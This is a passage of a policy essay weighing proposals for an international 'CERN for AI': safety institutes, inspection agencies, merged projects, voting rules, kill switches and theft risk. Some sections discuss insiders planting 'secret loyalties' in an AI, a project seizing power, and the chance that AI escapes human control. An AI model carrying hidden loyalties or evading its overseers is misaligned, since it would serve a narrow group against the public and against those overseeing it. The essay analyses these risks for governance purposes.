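The safety research institute is the most like CERN commercially. Much safety research is a public good, useful to everyone but hard for any one company to profit from. Companies may therefore do too little of it, and they would lose little if states paid for more. But the institute would need access to models owned by the companies it studies, whereas CERN owns its accelerator.

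The 2023 proposal for an "AI Safety Project" recognized that companies would hesitate to lend their models, because a researcher with enough access could copy the weights, train another model to imitate the original's answers, or learn how to build a similar one. It therefore suggests giving researchers only the access each task requires. They can run many tests through the same kind of remote connection that customers use. Studying a model's internal workings requires the weights, but perhaps an older model would be enough.

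Recruitment is a second worry, because researchers who join the institute leave the companies that build frontier systems, which may then have less safety expertise. The 2023 proposal suggests letting people hold posts at both. Elliot Jones, writing for Chatham House, adds that some researchers may not want to work in a public body that gets access to the best systems late. Pay matters too, and the European plan budgets an average of €500,000 per employee per year.

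Jones also fears capture, in which companies would come to steer the institute through their money and expertise. He thinks CERN's system of one vote per state could offer some protection. But a council vote can't make a company give the institute access to its models, and an institute that relies on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. Jones's comparison with aerospace suggests a better remedy, since the law requires aerospace companies to share safety information. An AI institute with similar legal backing could publish results that a company disliked and still get access to its next model.

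### The inspection agency and the feasibility dilemma

The LessWrong post that wants an inspection agency instead of a CERN for AI presents these difficulties as a dilemma. Politicians might fund a public lab that tries to catch up with the leading companies, but it would do little for safety. Pausing development and then merging those companies would help, but the author considers this unrealistic. He or she thinks that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, so a research institute without power over companies wouldn't change much either. The author wants states to first agree on red lines that no developer may cross, and then create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections.

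The first half of the dilemma holds for a lab that trails the companies and copies their methods. It is less convincing for research that companies neglect. Rendall and colleagues argue that joint safety research might succeed even if other international efforts fail, and would make it more likely that whoever first deploys superintelligent AI knows how to control it. But a developer with that knowledge may still not take the time to use it, and Rendall and colleagues also warn that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. Safety research would help most where its results are easy to adopt, or where a regulator can require them.

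For now, it would probably be difficult to get companies and states to join. Bostrom calls the prospect of the United States, China and others closing their own efforts in favour of one project "quite remote", and Rendall and colleagues compare plans for an international AI monopoly with the failed attempts to put atomic energy under international control. Intelsat shows that a leading power will sometimes share a valuable technology, but it was set up before private owners had a working system to defend. A serious accident could change governments' minds, but it would also make other arrangements easier, including strict regulation of the existing companies. Supporters of a merger would still have to show that it was better than those alternatives.

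One clear commercial advantage of an inspection agency is that companies keep their businesses. According to the post, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each called for some form of international oversight. They have little to lose by making such calls until an inspector asks to see a training run. States' support would be tested too, since inspections might expose their secrets and a rival might cheat anyway. Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on AI development would hold in the long run, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligent AI with widely available hardware that inspectors would struggle to track.

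## Concentrated power and single points of failure

If an armed faction seized the Large Hadron Collider, it couldn't run the machine without CERN's engineers and a large supply of electricity, and the machine would produce only collision data. Physicists would lose years of work, but nobody else would have to do what the faction wanted, and the authorities could cut the power and wait.

If the faction seized the world's only frontier AI project, it could use the most capable AI to break into other countries' networks, design weapons or build a still better system, and nobody else would have anything to match it. It might need few of the original staff, because the AI could do much of their work. A few managers or one member government could also take control from inside, without weapons, by quietly changing whose orders the system follows.

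Critics who fear this outcome rely on three premises:

1. One project holds the most capable AI.
2. Whoever controls that AI gains power over everyone else.
3. The project's rules cannot reliably bind the people who control it.

CERN's good record offers little reassurance, because its members could never gain much by breaking its rules.

This argument applies most strongly to a merged frontier project, because its purpose is to put the best AI in one place, and especially to a plan like MAGIC, which would ban all competitors. A new public lab would add a competitor, so it would spread power unless it overtook everyone else. A safety research institute would not hold the most capable system. One company could also pull far ahead without a merger, so critics need to show that a merger would make the danger worse.

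### How a laboratory could become a government

MacAskill and Hadshar describe an extreme case in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide which rules it follows, and the obvious choice is to give the project's board the final say. If that AGI soon led to superintelligence, the board might control systems that could automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers and stop anyone else from developing a rival. Nobody could then force the project to give power back, though it could still choose to.

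MacAskill and Hadshar present this as a possibility to plan for. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much of it happens inside one project. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and that others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. These doubts make world domination seem less likely, but a faction that couldn't disarm a nuclear power might still take over its own country.

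MacAskill and Hadshar argue that a private company is less likely to become a world government than a government or international project, because its own government can monitor it and step in. Foreign countries could pressure a government project by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. An international project would be harder to pressure, because it would combine several countries' forces and might include the whole chip supply chain. Adding members therefore weakens the outside checks on a project, even though it creates internal ones. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer several governments to one, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

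They would limit control to democracies, partly because they doubt that the United States would accept a global vote. They also argue that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. They are treating each tenfold increase as equally valuable, which the billions left out have little reason to accept.

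### One Western project or several

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask whether the West should have one AGI project or several. They define centralising as merging the existing projects or closing all but the leader, and they use "Western" to mean roughly "American". An American project would not be international like CERN, but much of their reasoning applies to any merger.

A single project would have no Western competitor to race. Davidson and Hadshar doubt this would help much, because regulation could also restrain racing and companies sometimes compete to look safer by publishing safety research or examining each other's systems. A single project could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to slow down near the end. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model's weights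 or blockading Taiwan, and politicians would find it hard to pause a project they had founded to beat China.

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competitors have the expertise to spot misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell good systems cheaply, which gives the rest of the world access to advanced AI. A monopoly could keep its best system for itself, and it would probably be closer to the US government, since a president can give more time to a single project than to each of several. Davidson and Hadshar think this would make a coup easier. Insiders might give the AI "secret loyalties", hidden biases in favour of a small group, and few outside experts would be able to detect them.

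They find the overall effect of centralising "very unclear", but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. They think designing the arrangement well matters more than whether it has one project or several. In the comments, one author later said they were more worried about racing than before, but still thought two projects were probably better than one, and two better than six.

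One commenter objected that this verdict depends on a low estimate of the chance that AI itself takes over, which the authors put below 10%, because it hardly matters who controlled the AI if people lose control of it. Another commenter argued that regulation strict enough to stop companies racing would amount to centralisation anyway. The authors replied that they call development centralised only when a single project trains the largest models. Regulation would still leave several groups with powerful systems, which is the protection the authors want to keep.

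Commenters also discussed a global project, which is closer to CERN. One argued that the case for merging American and Chinese projects is probably stronger than the case for merging American projects with each other, because the US government can regulate a race between its own companies but not a race with China. The same commenter conceded that a merger with China would lose most of the security benefits.

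### Sharing control of a single project

Brundage thinks people should separate where AI capabilities are located from who has power over them. One project could hold the capabilities while governments and the public helped set the rules for the AI's behaviour and decide how much risk to accept. The higher the stakes of a decision, the more groups would have to approve it, much as American states vote on changes to the constitution. Besides CERN, he points to electricity companies, which tend towards monopoly, so governments require them to provide wide access.

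But an electricity company obeys its regulator because the state is much stronger than it is. The critics fear that a "CERN for AI" could become stronger than the governments overseeing it. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances.

MacAskill tries to answer that with physical controls as well as votes. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his proposal for a temporary monopoly on AGI, modelled on Intelsat. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chip-making: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract development to one or more companies and ban frontier training elsewhere in their territory.

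The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the other eight founders could block one, even though the eight would have only 15% of the votes between them. MacAskill's examples of major decisions are what to align the AI to, whether to release its weights and whether to deploy it. He doesn't list starting a larger training run, so the other founders might have no veto over that.

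The United States might also ignore a vote, so half the data centres would be in other countries and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches. If it proves technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. These controls are a much better answer to the critics than voting rules alone. They would be weakest once the AI was running, because the project has to unlock the weights to use them. Troops in an American data centre might also disable a kill switch before anyone abroad used it.

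MacAskill only tentatively favours this project. He worries that it would be bureaucratic and might concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. The arrangement would expire at most five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first, but by then the allies might have lost the bargaining power to negotiate a fair replacement.

CERN's rule of one vote per state would probably not last in a project to build superintelligence. A CERN member that is outvoted may lose some money, and it can opt out of a programme it dislikes, but no country could opt out of the effects of superintelligence. Forethought calculates that the rule would give each of about 100 smaller countries at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. If votes were allocated by population instead, a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore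 want fixed, weighted voting shares. The CERN rule has a better chance in a safety research institute, where a large state would lose much less by being outvoted.

Belfield compares an American-led project with allies to a private project and a purely national one. He ranks the three on seven properties:

| Property | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
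| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a race | Allied | Private | National |
| Avoiding armed conflict | Allied | Private | National |
| Resistance to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

Belfield ranks the allied project first on legitimacy because several democracies would be accountable for it. He also ranks it first on preventing misuse because more people would take part in decisions, and a leader planning a surprise attack would have to secure the allies' cooperation in secret. These rankings are his judgements, and they don't show how large the gaps are. The ranking on misuse also depends on allies having real influence, although he expects the US government to make the final decisions. He argues that allies could withdraw their money, talent and chip-making equipment.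 This threat would be strong while the project was still being built, but much weaker once it had an AI that made their contributions unnecessary.

### When the only project fails

A single project could also go badly wrong without anyone seizing power. It would be a *single point of failure*, a component whose failure brings down the whole system because nothing can replace it. If CERN's collider breaks, physicists wait for repairs. At the only frontier AI project, by contrast, thieves could copy the model weights, saboteurs could damage the systems, the safety plan could be mistaken, or the managers could be slow or incompetent.

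Suppose five companies have equally capable systems, and each independently has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is then 41% (1 − 0.9^5). A merged project would be a more tempting target, but if its risk were 20%, a theft would still be about half as likely as with five companies. One of Davidson and Hadshar's commenters made the same point with a 50% risk for one project and 33% for each of three, which gives a 70% chance of at least one theft among the three. Companies also differ in how careful they are. If one of the five had a 30% risk, the chance of at least one theft would rise from 41% to 54%.

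But if there is only one project, a thief who robs it has a copy of the best AI available for defence. After a theft from one of five companies, the other four still have systems that the thief hasn't copied. How much this helps depends on whether the companies are likely to fail together. They may use the same chips and software, for example, and a flaw in either could expose them all. In each five-company case below, every company has a 10% risk.

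| Illustrative case | At least one system stolen | Every system stolen |
|---|---|---|
| One merged project with a 20% risk | 20% | 20% |
| Five independent companies | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five companies with a 5% chance of a flaw that exposes them all | 28% | 5% |
| Five companies that always fail together | 10% | 10% |

When companies share the same flaws, thieves are less likely to steal anything, but much more likely to get everything if they succeed. If five companies always fail together, none of them can serve as a backup for the others.

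The answer also depends on how capable the AI is. If one stolen copy is enough to cause a catastrophe, one project with a 20% risk of theft is better than five independent ones with a combined risk of 41%. If rivals can use their own AI to contain the damage, five may be better, though on these numbers they would have to prevent a little over half the harm. One author suggested in the comments that several projects are better for now and the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons able to end the world.

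The 20% figure is the most debatable. Government protection might bring it below 10%, while a determined foreign state might push it far higher. Another commenter argued for comparing projects at the same level of capability rather than on the same date, since a merged project might reach dangerous systems sooner. Commenters disagreed about whether membership in a global project would remove states' reason to steal or would help spies take its methods home to secret national projects.

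The same arithmetic applies to mistaken safety plans. If each company that builds superhuman AI has an independent 5% chance of losing control of it, five companies have a 23% chance that at least one does, so one commenter wanted as few attempts as possible. One of the authors replied that more attempts also give more chances of success, and would rather have five projects of which two had solved the safety problem than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. This argument holds only if a safe AI can protect people from an unsafe one, which it could not do if attack were much easier than defence.

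Poor management is harder to quantify. A single project is likely to be less well run than the best of several competitors, and it may back the wrong technology for decades. Some commenters thought this had happened in nuclear fusion, where supporters of one large type of reactor, the tokamak, won most of the government funding. Others replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics. The example matters because proponents often cite the fusion project ITER alongside CERN as a model.

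### Room to slow down

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives the case for accepting some of these risks. If each additional frontier developer brings large safety and security risks, protecting one may be easier than protecting many. A joint project could also pause if a member had serious concerns. The paper acknowledges the counterargument that parallel efforts may find better safety methods faster. The worst case it considers is an oppressive government that monopolises AI.

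A pause helps only if nobody outside the project can catch up. Brundage accepts that outsiders' abilities would limit how long the project could wait. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) presents a global project as a way to balance development and safety, but assumes that everyone outside the project would still be restricted. It also warns that the project could become powerful relative to any single member state.

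The most detailed safeguards are for a project run by the US government alone. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends seven:

- **Reporting:** Staff must report dangerous capabilities quickly, and they have protected ways to dissent.
- **Pauses:** Any member of the technical staff can trigger a short halt, but longer ones need senior approval.
- **A board:** Civilian experts with legal powers from Congress must approve each major stage by a supermajority.
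- **Audit:** Internal auditors check the safety work, while a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe.
- **Crisis planning:** A separate body tracks rivals' progress and prepares for events such as stolen weights or an internal coup.
- **Verification:** Researchers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement to limit AI.
- **Automated research:** The board limits how much authority AI systems get and how far they can speed up AI development.

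These measures would help most against a mistaken safety plan, because bad news would reach people with the power to stop the work. They also create some openings for sabotage, since a disloyal employee could halt a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that risk and limits it by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. Teams would have to show the board that a system is safe before going further, but she admits that nobody yet knows how to do this for AI much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time.

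The safeguards do much less about concentrated power, which Hastings-Woodhouse leaves outside the scope of her paper. The board's powers come from Congress, and its job is to judge technical safety, not what the government does with the AI. Her plan for stopping an internal coup includes emergency shutdowns and military intervention. These might work against rebellious managers, but the president commands the military, so they would offer little protection if the president led the coup.
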